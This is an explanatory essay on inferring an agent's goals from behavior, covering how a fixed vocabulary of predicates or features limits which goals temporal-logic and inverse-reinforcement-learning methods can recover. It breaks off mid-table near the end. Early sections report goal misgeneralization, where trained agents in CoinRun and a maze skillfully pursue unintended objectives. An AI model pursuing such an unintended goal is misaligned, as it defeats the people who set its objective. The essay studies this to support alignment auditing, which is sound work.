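# How a fixed predicate vocabulary limits the goals that can be inferred from behavior

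## Inferring goals from behavior with a fixed list of predicates

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behavior. The agent may be a person showing a robot how to lay a table, a program that plays a video game, or a language model. Researchers usually start by listing yes-or-no properties of the world, such as "the cup is on the table", or numerical measurements. A program then looks for the combination of listed items that best accounts for the behavior, so it can only infer goals that can be expressed using those items.

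An observer who assumes that a trained agent pursues whatever its training rewarded can be wrong, even when the agent scores well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward, to train agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no reward for anything else. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there past enemies and obstacles. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skillfully as before. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) had the same outcome.

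Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, which the training reward encodes, from the *behavioral objective*, which the agent appears to optimize. In CoinRun the two coincided on every training level, so no training score could distinguish them. In another game, a maze that rewarded only opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce went on to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, even in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the coin's position mattered would know to do this. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

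Researchers are therefore interested in inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues write a formula for the probability of each behavioral objective given what the agent did, but someone has to supply the set of candidate objectives. The most explicit way of supplying it comes from robotics.

### States, predicates and label traces

A *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, in the raw form the instruments record. For a person laying a table, it might hold the position and angle of every plate and of the person's wrists. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from the start to the end of the task, sometimes with the agent's actions included. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of a state. Logicians and most of the robotics papers use the term "atomic proposition" or just "proposition". The *vocabulary* is the fixed list of predicates,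 or of numerical features, available to the inference method. The *labeling function* turns a raw state into a row of true and false values, one for each predicate. Applying it to every state in a trajectory gives a sequence of rows called the *label trace*.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, use a vocabulary of three predicates for a small table-setting problem: whether the fork, the bowl and the plate are each in their correct place. If a person puts down the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork in the drawer, the label trace looks like this:

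| Step | Plate | Bowl | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | true | false |

The robotics papers state goals about such traces in *linear temporal logic*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The papers mostly use three of these time operators.

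- "Eventually bowl" holds if the bowl predicate is true at some step. In the trace above it is true from step 2, so the formula holds.
- "Always not fork" holds if the fork predicate is false at every step, as it is here. "Always plate" fails, because the plate is not yet in place at step 0.
- "Not bowl until plate" holds if the plate predicate becomes true at some step and the bowl predicate is false at every step before that. The trace satisfies it. Swap the plate and bowl columns and the formula fails, since at step 1 the bowl is down and the plate is not.

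The swapped trace ends in the same state as the original, so a goal that mentions only the final arrangement could not distinguish them. This is the main reason for using temporal logic. A *specification* is a goal written as a temporal logic formula, which a trajectory either satisfies or violates. The *grammar* consists of the operators and any templates that restrict how they combine.

A few demonstrations usually satisfy many different specifications. The trace in the table fits "never place the fork, and eventually place the bowl", but it also fits a stricter goal that adds "and no bowl until the plate is down". Shah and colleagues represent the uncertainty about which specification is correct by assigning each one a probability. In their example, the looser formula has probability 0.7 and the stricter one 0.3.

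Bayes' theorem says how such probabilities should change with evidence. The *hypothesis space* is the set of candidate goals that receive any probability. The *prior*, P(φ), is the probability of a candidate φ before anyone looks at the behavior. The *likelihood*, P(D | φ), is the probability of observing the data D if φ is the true goal. The *posterior* combines them:

P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′)

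where the sum in the denominator runs over every φ′ in the hypothesis space. Dividing by that sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

### Bayesian specification inference

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds on these parts a complete method that takes demonstrations of a task and returns a posterior over formulas. An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), also handles demonstrations that an expert has marked as failures.

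Linear temporal logic permits infinitely many formulas, so a template first restricts the candidates to the form φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order, where ∧ means "and".

- The global part lists predicates that must hold at every step, for example "the wrist is clear of the centerpiece".
- The eventual part lists subtasks that the demonstrator must complete at some point. Each may carry a condition fixed at the start: the dessert spoon must reach the table if the menu includes dessert.
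- The order part lists pairs of subtasks, with the demand that one not be complete until the other is. If the large plate must precede the small plate and the small plate must precede the bowl, the formula also contains the implied pair, large plate before bowl.

To sample the global and eventual parts from the prior, the program includes each candidate predicate independently with probability 0.8. The order part has three alternative priors. Prior 1 puts all subtasks in a single strict sequence, with every permutation equally likely. Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and cuts the shuffled list at random, with probability 0.3 after each item, so that order matters within each piece but not between pieces. Prior 3 arranges the subtasks in branching trees, in which a subtask must precede everything below it. The hypothesis space is finite under all three priors. For example, with five candidate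 constraints, five subtasks and prior 1, it contains 2⁵ × 2⁵ × 5! = 122,880 formulas.

The likelihood of a demonstration depends on the physics of the task and the habits of the demonstrator. The method assumes knowledge of neither, so it uses a substitute based on the number of parts in the formula and whether the demonstration satisfies it. A formula with N parts joined by "and" has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false parts, and only one satisfies the whole formula. If all combinations were equally likely, a random trajectory would satisfy the formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. A demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore gives it a weight proportional to 2ᴺ, and a demonstration that violates it gives it a small weight ε. The value of ε is set so that one violation cancels the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

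This is a version of the *size principle*, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum formulated for learning concepts from examples. The principle is that, among hypotheses that fit the data, each example supports the narrower ones more strongly. If the order of plate and bowl did not matter, it would be an odd coincidence for every demonstrator to put the plate down first.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two subtasks, A and B. The loose formula, "eventually A and eventually B", has two parts. The strict formula adds a third, "not B until A". A demonstration that completes A first satisfies both formulas and favors the strict one by 2³/2² = 2 to 1. After ten such demonstrations, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1, enough to outweigh a prior that favors the loose formula fairly strongly. If the second demonstration instead completes B first, it violates the strict formula,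 which scores ε on that demonstration while the loose formula scores 4. The combined ratio then falls to 2 × ε/4, or ε/2, which nearly rules out the strict formula.

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood without the size principle, which gave every satisfied formula the same weight, 1 − ε, whatever its length. The posterior then shifted toward short, uninformative formulas that all the demonstrations happened to satisfy. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also estimates the probability of yes-or-no specifications, but with a different likelihood. It adapts a principle from inverse reinforcement learning, a numerical approach to the same problem, and so includes a model of the task's dynamics in the calculation.

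Summing over the whole hypothesis space is slow, so the program samples from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It holds one formula at a time, proposes another, and scores both by prior times likelihood. It always moves to the new formula if that formula scores higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one. Over many rounds, the share of rounds spent on each formula approximates its posterior probability. The program drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100. It outputs a list of formulas with their probabilities, and the most probable formula serves as the best single estimate.

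All of this assumes that the vocabulary is given. Shah and colleagues state that the labeling function "is known a priori", and they assume that the required predicates are known too, along with which of them are candidates for the global part and which mark the completion of subtasks. Under these assumptions, they write, finding the right formula means finding three subsets: the constraints that always hold, the subtasks that matter, and the ordered pairs. They also assume that the label trace is enough to decide whether any candidate formula is true, and the program never goes back to the raw states. The 2023 paper lists its reliance on given predicates as an open limitation and suggests learning the classifiers behind them together with the formula.

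There are good practical reasons to fix the list of predicates. A program that does so was compared with TempLogIn, a tool that works out the predicates as it searches for formulas. With three clauses, TempLogIn finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the task's temporal behavior. With five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

### How well it recovers a known goal

Each formula is treated as a set of parts, and the output's score is the *Jaccard index*: the number of parts that the inferred and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. Identical formulas score 1. If the true formula has twelve parts and the inferred one has the same twelve plus one extra constraint, the score is 12/13, or about 0.92.

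The synthetic tests place an agent on a plane with points to visit and threats to avoid. In one scenario, it must visit four points in a fixed order. In another, it must visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order and may visit points 2 and 4 at any time. The journal version adds a scenario with five points and no required order. With ten or more demonstrations, both prior 2 and prior 3 put the true formula among their top five candidates in the partly ordered scenario and ranked it first in the unordered one. In the fixed-order scenario, prior 2 recovered the exact formula given enough data, while prior 3 still had not recovered it after 30 demonstrations. Prior 1 was not tested on the partly ordered scenario because it assigns zero probability to the true formula.

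The real-world task was setting a table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with eight pieces of tableware, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. A piece's predicate was true when its position and angle were within a set tolerance of its proper place. The true specification required keeping the wrists away from the centerpiece, placing every piece the meal called for, and putting down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With prior 2, the true formula was among the top five candidates in every case. With prior 3, the program added ordering constraints. On the full set of demonstrations, these included a spurious rule that the fork be placed before the spoon. The reported similarity to the true formula is over 90% for both the synthetic and table-setting tasks, though the conclusion of the 2023 paper says "up to 90%".

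These are respectable results for the problem as posed, but in both domains the researchers wrote the correct answer in the same predicates they then gave to the program. The Jaccard index also assumes a shared vocabulary, since it compares subsets of one list. The figure therefore measures how well the method picks the right combination from a sufficient list of predicates, but not how well it does when the list lacks a predicate the goal requires. One NeurIPS review of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) criticized the experiments for a different reason, saying they were "far too simple" to show the method's value.

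The 2023 paper includes one domain without a known formula, a set of 24 simulated air-combat exercises in which an expert judged whether the friendly side had met each of three mission objectives. The researchers again chose the predicates, this time with experts' help (for example, "either strike aircraft shot down"). When the program learned from successful missions alone, its formulas correctly rejected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failed missions for the three objectives. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, accepted every mission when trained on the same data. When trained on both successes and failures, the transformer did better on two of the three objectives. These results are evidence that the chosen predicates captured much of what the expert cared about. They are weaker evidence that the inferred formulas matched the expert's criteria, since different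 criteria can sort 24 missions in nearly the same way.

### The numerical counterpart: weighted features

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same kind of record but looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, where a specification gives only pass or fail. A common choice is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

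Each feature f is a measurement, and each weight w represents how much the agent cares about that measurement and whether it prefers more or less of it. For a delivery robot, the features might be travel time, energy use and distance from the nearest pedestrian. The researcher fixes the features, and the program infers the weights. The feature list is thus a numerical vocabulary, and the weighted sum serves as its grammar.

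Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply a Bayesian version of this to a language model. They first trained a model to give less toxic continuations of a prompt, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from behavior. Their data are pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the model after this training and one from a baseline model. A fixed, pretrained encoder turns each text o into a list of numbers φ(o), and they model the reward as R(o) = θ·φ(o), where θ is a list of unknown weights.

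The prior on θ is a bell curve centered on zero in every direction, which favors no feature over any other. The likelihood treats each pair as a choice. The probability that the trained model's text o⁺ is chosen over the baseline text o⁻ is σ(α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))), where α is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With α = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward 2 higher for o⁺ gives about 0.88. Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs and applying Bayes' theorem gives a posterior over weights, which is then approximated with a simpler distribution. A wide posterior means that many reward functions fit the behavior.

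The list of numbers the encoder computes is fixed before inference begins, even though nobody chose them individually and most have no name in English. The posterior covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those numbers.

### Applying goal inference to trained systems

Several methods for studying the goals of language models analyze models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning a model toward responses that people rate highly. The reward comes from a second neural network, which is hard to interpret.

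In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct such a reward from responses alone. They train a network to distinguish the tuned model's answer from several answers by the untuned model, use the network's score as the reward, and break that score into a weighted sum of learned features. The reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true one in every configuration they tested. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions as code and improve them by an evolutionary search against expert trajectories. Because the resulting reward is code, a person can read and check it.

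In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a language model a goal square to reach in a grid world and compare its moves with the best possible ones. The model was usually competent, but when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, it collected the key in 17% of runs. They warn that behavior alone is an uncertain guide to a model's goals, because a model that keeps missing a target may have the goal of reaching it but lack the skill. They therefore also examine the model's internal activity.

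An agent's mistaken beliefs can also make its goals hard to infer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a pizza-delivery drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the destination. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic, and an observer who assumes the map is correct would infer that its goal was to leave the pizza there. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so no method can recover both from behavior alone.

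The choice of list also matters for language models. Developers often track a model's training by scoring its answers on qualities chosen in advance, such as helpfulness or brevity. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) object that such lists can omit "unknown unknowns", changes in behavior that nobody thought to score. Their method instead gives a language model the examples that the objectives found so far explain worst, and the model proposes new objectives in plain English.

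## Which goals a vocabulary can express

The choice of predicates limits the goals an inference method can return, even before anyone collects behavior. A labeling function is designed to discard most of the raw state. Shah and colleagues point out that the difficulty of their table-setting problem depends on the number of predicates, not on the size of the raw state, which records the position and angle of every object. But discarding this detail means that two different raw trajectories can have the same label trace, in which case they satisfy the same temporal logic formulas.

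### Why formulas cannot separate trajectories with the same labels

The claim is that if two trajectories, x and y, have the same label trace, every formula has the same truth value on x as on y at every step. The proof can follow the order in which *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) defines the truth of a formula, starting from single predicates and working up to larger formulas.

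- Start with a single predicate p. Whether p is true at step t is an entry in row t of the label trace. The two trajectories have the same rows, so p is true at step t in both or in neither.
- Now suppose that x and y agree on φ and on ψ at every step. The truth of "φ and ψ" at step t depends only on the truth of φ and ψ at step t, so x and y agree on it too. The same goes for "or" and "not".
- The truth of "eventually φ" at step t depends only on whether φ is true at step t or at some later step. "Always φ" and "φ until ψ" also depend only on the truth of their parts from step t onward. So x and y agree on these formulas as well.

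The claim holds for every formula by induction, because each formula is built from predicates using finitely many operators. A trajectory satisfies a specification if the formula is true at step 0, so x and y satisfy exactly the same specifications.

An *expressible goal* is one that some formula over the vocabulary states exactly. The proof shows that a goal is not expressible if two trajectories have the same label trace but only one achieves the goal. The converse also holds if trajectories have a maximum length and the grammar allows all of temporal logic. There are then finitely many label traces, and a formula can describe each one completely, row by row. Joining the descriptions of the successful traces with "or" gives a formula for the goal, though usually a very long one.

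More demonstrations or a different prior do not help to infer an inexpressible goal. They change the probabilities of the formulas, but each formula is still either true of both trajectories or false of both. New operators do not help either if their truth depends only on the label trace, because each one only adds another case to the proof.

In Brafman and colleagues' model, a state is a row of truth values, so different states always have different labels. Two states can share the same labels when the raw state contains more than the labels record, as it does on a real table.

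### A grid with shaded cells

A small example makes the limit easy to count. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid. At each step it moves to an adjacent cell or stays where it is. The vocabulary has two predicates: A is true in the top two rows, and B is true in the left two columns. Some of the cells are shaded, and the agent wants to be in those, but "shaded" is not a predicate. The labels divide the grid into four quadrants:

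| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A, B | A, B | A | A |
| Row 2 | A, B | A, B | A | A |
| Row 3 | B | B | neither | neither |
| Row 4 | B | B | neither | neither |

A goal of the form "be in this set of cells" either includes or excludes each of the 16 cells, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such goals. A formula has the same truth value in all four cells of a quadrant, so an expressible set must include or exclude each quadrant as a whole. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 expressible goals, or 1 in 4,096.

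Time operators make many more goals expressible, but still not all of them. Ignoring limits on movement, there are 16³ = 4,096 sequences of three cells but only 4³ = 64 label traces of that length. So only 2⁶⁴ of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible goals about these sequences are expressible.

Suppose the top-left corner is the only shaded cell. Two agents start in row 3, column 1, and both move up to row 2, column 1. One then moves up into the shaded corner, while the other moves right to row 2, column 2. Both have the label trace "B", "A and B", "A and B", but only the first has reached the shaded cell, so no formula over A and B can state the goal "eventually shaded". The goal an inference method returns instead depends on whether the shade covers most of one quadrant, coincides with a predicate along the observed paths, or takes up an equal share of every quadrant.

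Logicians use a similar argument to show that one concept cannot be defined in terms of others. Alessandro Padoa presented it at a philosophy congress in Paris in 1900. Hodges (2007) explains in *Tarski on Padoa's method* that the method is to find two models of a theory that are identical except for the concept in question. He illustrates it with Adolf Lindenbaum's 1926 result that "between" cannot be defined from "equally far apart" on the line of real numbers. One can rearrange the numbers in a way that preserves every equality of distances but moves some numbers out from between two others. The corresponding step in the grid is to swap a shaded cell with an unshaded one in the same quadrant, which moves the shade but leaves A and B unchanged.

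Padoa also claimed that the method detects every undefinable concept. Hodges gives a counterexample from arithmetic, a concept that has no definition even though no such pair of models exists. Similarly, when trajectories can be arbitrarily long or templates restrict the formulas, a goal that never separates two trajectories with the same labels may still have no formula, because the grammar is too weak.

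### Goals that only the grammar rules out

A grammar for the grid that allowed only "and", applied to predicates and their negations, could express 10 of the 16 sets of quadrants. It would miss the four sets made of three quadrants, such as "A or B", and the two diagonal pairs, such as top-left with bottom-right. Adding "or" makes these six expressible, but no sets beyond the 16. Templates can also exclude goals. The prior of Shah and colleagues that puts all subtasks in one strict sequence excludes their partly ordered task, even though every predicate the task needs is available.

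A reward that is a weighted sum of features has both kinds of limit. Two outcomes with the same feature values get the same reward, whatever the weights. The sum also restricts how features combine. If R = w₁A + w₂B, where A and B are 1 when true and 0 when false, then the rewards of the top-left and bottom-right quadrants add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the rewards of the other two. No weights can therefore give a reward of 1 to each quadrant in the first pair and 0 to each in the second, even with a constant added to R.

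Full temporal logic cannot express every goal either. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proves that no temporal logic formula can express the condition that a predicate p is true at every even-numbered step and may be true or false at the others. Regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can express it as "p, then anything" repeated forever. In the grid, a patrol with such a goal might have to be in the top half at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on.

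Wolper's proof uses infinite sequences in which p is false at exactly one step. The operator "next φ" means that φ is true at the following step. Wolper shows, by another induction on the formula, that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such sequences whose false step comes after step n. A formula with three of these operators therefore has the same truth value on a patrol that leaves the top half only at step 4, which breaks the rule, as on one that leaves it only at step 5, which keeps the rule.

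These two patrols have different label traces, so a richer grammar can express the rule. Wolper extended temporal logic with operators for every pattern that can be written as a regular expression, and found that deciding whether a formula can be satisfied stayed in the same complexity class. Adding a predicate that alternates between true and false at each step would also make the rule expressible.

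Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a *reward machine* for such goals. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of internal states, with rules for changing state as labels arrive and for giving rewards. Two alternating states are enough to track even and odd steps for the patrol. But a reward machine cannot count without limit, for example to record how often the agent has visited a cell, because it has finitely many states. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters for such tasks. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory from which the most recently stored item comes out first. Their machine can reward an agent for finding a treasure in a maze and returning along the same route. It stores each move on the way in and checks the moves off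 in reverse order on the way out.

None of these additions makes "eventually shaded" expressible. At each step, the new label and the memory's current contents determine the next contents and the reward. Two trajectories with the same label trace start with the same memory, so they have the same memory and earn the same reward at every step. This is true even of machines with two or more counters, which, as Varricchione and colleagues note, can simulate any computer program.

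The general reward machine defined by Toro Icarte and colleagues is an exception because it outputs a reward function over raw states and actions. Their *simple* reward machine outputs a number that depends only on its internal state and the label. Even with a single internal state, the general version can express any reward that depends only on the latest move, including a reward for entering a shaded cell, but someone has to write the shade into that reward function. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) infer simple reward machines from sequences of labels and rewards.

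The grammar of a goal language limits what it can express even when its vocabulary is complete. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of an agent's possible policies each can produce. For temporal logic, they made every possible transition its own predicate, so the vocabulary could distinguish any two moves. They still proved that temporal logic, reward machines and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four cannot.

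### Cut-offs inside predicates

A predicate's name can make it hard to notice that a vocabulary lacks a distinction. In the navigation tests of Shah and colleagues, the predicate for visiting a point of interest is true when the agent is within a fixed radius of the point. Suppose the radius is one meter and the demonstrator is trying to get within 10 centimeters to press a button. A path that ends 90 centimeters away can have the same label trace as one that ends 5 centimeters away, so the vocabulary can't express the demonstrator's goal, even though it has a predicate for visiting the point.

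One cut-off can also affect several predicates. The same tests use an avoidance radius around each threat, and an agent violates the safety rule if it comes within that radius. Points of interest within the radius also count as inaccessible, and the agent has to visit only the accessible ones. If the researchers chose a larger radius than the demonstrator had in mind, a deliberate visit to a point near a threat would look like a safety violation at a place the agent had no need to visit.

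The table-setting predicates have tolerances for position and angle, so no formula over them can express the goal of a host who wants the fork exactly parallel to the knife.

### When the labels are sufficient

Work on reward machines states the requirement as a condition on the labeling function. According to Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the labels must preserve enough information about the history to determine the reward and the end of the task. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, had asked that traces be "faithful representations of history". Write r(h) for the reward after a history h, and λ(h) for its label trace. For a machine that works from labels alone, the condition is:

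if λ(h) = λ(h′), then r(h) = r(h′)

For a pass-or-fail goal, this means that the goal never separates two trajectories with the same label trace.

Both papers use OfficeWorld, a 12 by 9 grid with a few labeled locations. In one task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. The label trace "nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office" is enough to show that the agent earned it. The labels would not be enough if the reward also depended on which unlabeled cells the agent crossed.

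*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where the condition fails. In a grid with two rows and five columns, the agent starts in the top-left cell, picks up coffee in the cell to its right, and must carry it to an office in row 2, column 4, while avoiding two cells that contain obstacles. Faulty sensor readings led the agent to label the cell directly above the office as "office" too. If the agent reaches this cell with the coffee and then steps down, it earns the reward. If it waits there for one step instead, it produces the same labels but earns nothing. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no reward machine over these labels can encode the reward.

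That conclusion holds only if the agent can stay where it is. If every action moved it to an adjacent cell, it could be in the mislabeled cell only at odd-numbered steps and in the real office only at even-numbered ones, just as a chess knight alternates between light and dark squares. A reward machine that tracked odd and even steps could then distinguish the two cells. Memory can therefore make up for a missing label when the possible moves let the history narrow down the current state, which is why the condition is about whole histories.

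Wrong labels are also easier to repair than missing predicates. Parac and colleagues model each sensor's error rates and calculate the probability that each predicate is true. Their agents did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines. In Verginis and colleagues' method, the agent corrects its labels as it receives more sensor readings, and the correct labels are enough for the coffee task. In the shaded grid, the condition would fail even if the sensors for A and B were perfect.

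### Expressible goals that a method can still miss

Enough evidence can overcome an expressible goal's low prior probability, but it cannot lead the observer to an inexpressible goal, which is not among the candidates. Suppose the agent wants to be in the top-left or bottom-right quadrant. The formula for this diagonal goal is "(A and B) or (not A and not B)", and a prior that favors short formulas might make it 500 times less probable than a formula that allows the whole grid. If the observer sees the agent at random places within its goal region, then by the size principle each sighting is twice as probable under the diagonal goal, because that goal covers only 8 of the grid's 16 cells. Nine sightings multiply the odds by 2⁹ = 512, which makes the diagonal goal more probable than the whole-grid goal.

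A vocabulary may also express two goals that lead to the same behavior, which makes them *unidentifiable*. Suppose a wall closes off the top-right quadrant. "Be in the top half" and "be in the top-left quadrant" are different formulas, but any agent in this grid that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function. Such machines differ only on label sequences that cannot occur in the environment. Their algorithm looks for the machine that fits the data with the fewest internal states. Preferring simpler machines is reasonable, but it provides no evidence about what the agent would do if the wall were removed.

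Changing the environment can distinguish two goals that fit the same behavior, provided the vocabulary can express the resulting difference in behavior. In CoinRun, moving the coin let human observers tell "reach the coin" from "reach the end of the level". But an inference program whose only predicate was "at the end of the level" could produce the same label trace for a run that collected the coin on the way and a run that ignored it.

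## When the answer is the nearest expressible goal

Suppose the shade covers the four cells of the top-left quadrant and the cell in the grid's top-right corner. With only the predicates A (the top two rows) and B (the left two columns), none of the 16 expressible sets of quadrants matches these five cells, but some come much closer than others.

| Candidate goal | Cells included | Shaded cells left out | Unshaded cells let in | Cells wrong |
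|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" (top-left quadrant) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A" (top half) | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "B" (left half) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Anywhere | 16 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

"A and B" is the largest expressible goal that lies entirely within the shade, and "A" is the smallest one that covers all of it. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak built a theory of *rough sets* around such pairs. The theory starts with blocks of items that the available descriptions cannot distinguish, here the quadrants of the grid. The *lower approximation* of a set consists of the blocks that lie entirely inside it, and the *upper approximation* consists of the blocks that overlap it. Pawlak measured accuracy by dividing the number of blocks in the lower approximation by the number in the upper one, which gives 1/2 here. An expressible set has an accuracy of 1.

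The closest expressible goal is the one with the fewest wrong cells, and it always lies between these two. It includes every quadrant with more than half of its cells shaded and leaves out every quadrant with fewer than half. Here it is "A and B", with one wrong cell. If two cells of the top-right quadrant were shaded, "A and B" and "A" would tie with two wrong cells each. With three shaded, "A" would be closest.

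Counting cells gives both kinds of error equal weight, but one kind often matters more. Someone sending a robot to stand in the shade should use the lower approximation, since every cell in it is shaded. Someone keeping the robot out of the shade should have it avoid the upper approximation, the whole top half, since that includes every shaded cell.

The same idea applies to goals about trajectories, with label traces as the blocks. The lower approximation of "eventually shaded" is "eventually A and B", because any trajectory that enters the top-left quadrant reaches the shade. The upper approximation is slightly narrower than "eventually A", because an agent that steps up into the top-right quadrant and straight back down cannot have reached the corner, and a formula can exclude that trace. A Bayesian method's preference among the candidates depends on how heavily its likelihood penalizes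 a sighting outside a candidate's cells.

### Teaching risk

With numerical features, the distance between the true goal and the nearest expressible one can be described geometrically. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner with different features. The true reward in a state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of true features and w is the vector of their weights, scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Mφ(s), where M is a linear map that may drop some features or add several together into one number.

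A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The vector μ(π) gives the expected total of each feature when an agent follows policy π, with later steps counting for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the true value of a policy is w·μ(π). The learner looks for a policy whose feature totals match the teacher's after M is applied to both.

The *kernel* of M is the set of feature changes that M maps to zero, so the learner cannot see them. The *teaching risk*, ρ, is the length of the part of w that lies in the kernel. It is 0 if the learner can see everything the reward depends on, and 1 if the learner can see none of it.

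The teaching risk limits how much worse the learner can do than the teacher, and the argument takes four steps.

1. Let d be the teacher's feature totals minus the learner's. If the two match perfectly through M, then Md = 0, so d lies in the kernel.
2. Split w into a part inside the kernel, w_unseen, and a part perpendicular to it, w_seen. Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero, so w_seen·d = 0.
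3. The gap in true value is therefore w·d = w_unseen·d.
4. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so |w·d| ≤ ρ‖d‖.

Suppose two features have true weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the learner sees only the first. The kernel contains every change in the second feature alone, so the teaching risk is 0.6. If the teacher's policy has feature totals of 5 and 4, and the learner's has totals of 5 and −1, the learner sees a perfect match because the first totals are equal. The true values are 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 for the teacher and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 for the learner. The gap of 3 equals 0.6 times the distance of 5 between the totals, so the bound cannot be tighter in general.

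The number of features the learner sees matters less than which combinations they preserve. A learner who saw only the sum of the two features would also have a single number, but the kernel would contain the changes that raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount. The risk would be (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14.

Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers a learner who matches the teacher only approximately. If the mismatch in the features the learner sees is smaller than ε, then

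gap in true value < ε/σ + ρD

Here σ is the smallest factor by which M scales any vector perpendicular to the kernel, and D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The proof splits d, like w, into visible and invisible parts. The visible part of d is shorter than ε/σ, and the invisible part contributes at most ρ times its length. For the learner who sees only the first feature, σ is 1. With ε = 0.1 and D = 10, the bound is 0.1 + 6 = 6.1, and better matching can reduce only the 0.1.

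The nearest expressible reward keeps the visible part of w and drops the rest. In the example this is 0.8f₁, which ranks policies in the same order as f₁ alone. A second theorem shows that at low risk this reward explains the teacher's behavior fairly well. With the remaining weights rescaled to length 1, the truly optimal policy scores within D‖M‖ρ/√(1 − ρ²) of the best possible under this reward, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. This bound is 0.75D for the learner who sees only the first feature, and it shrinks to zero as the risk does.

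Computing the teaching risk requires the true weights. The teacher knows them and can tell how much the learner is missing, but an observer inferring an unknown goal does not, so the observer cannot calculate the risk of relying on a particular list of features.

### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a row of five cells. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before scaling. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner's only feature indicates whether the agent is in the middle cell.

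The best policy moves right as fast as possible and then alternates between the last two cells. Haug and colleagues compare it with its mirror image and with two other policies, mirror images of each other, that stay near the middle.

| Cells the policy ends up alternating between | Average reward per step once there |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 |
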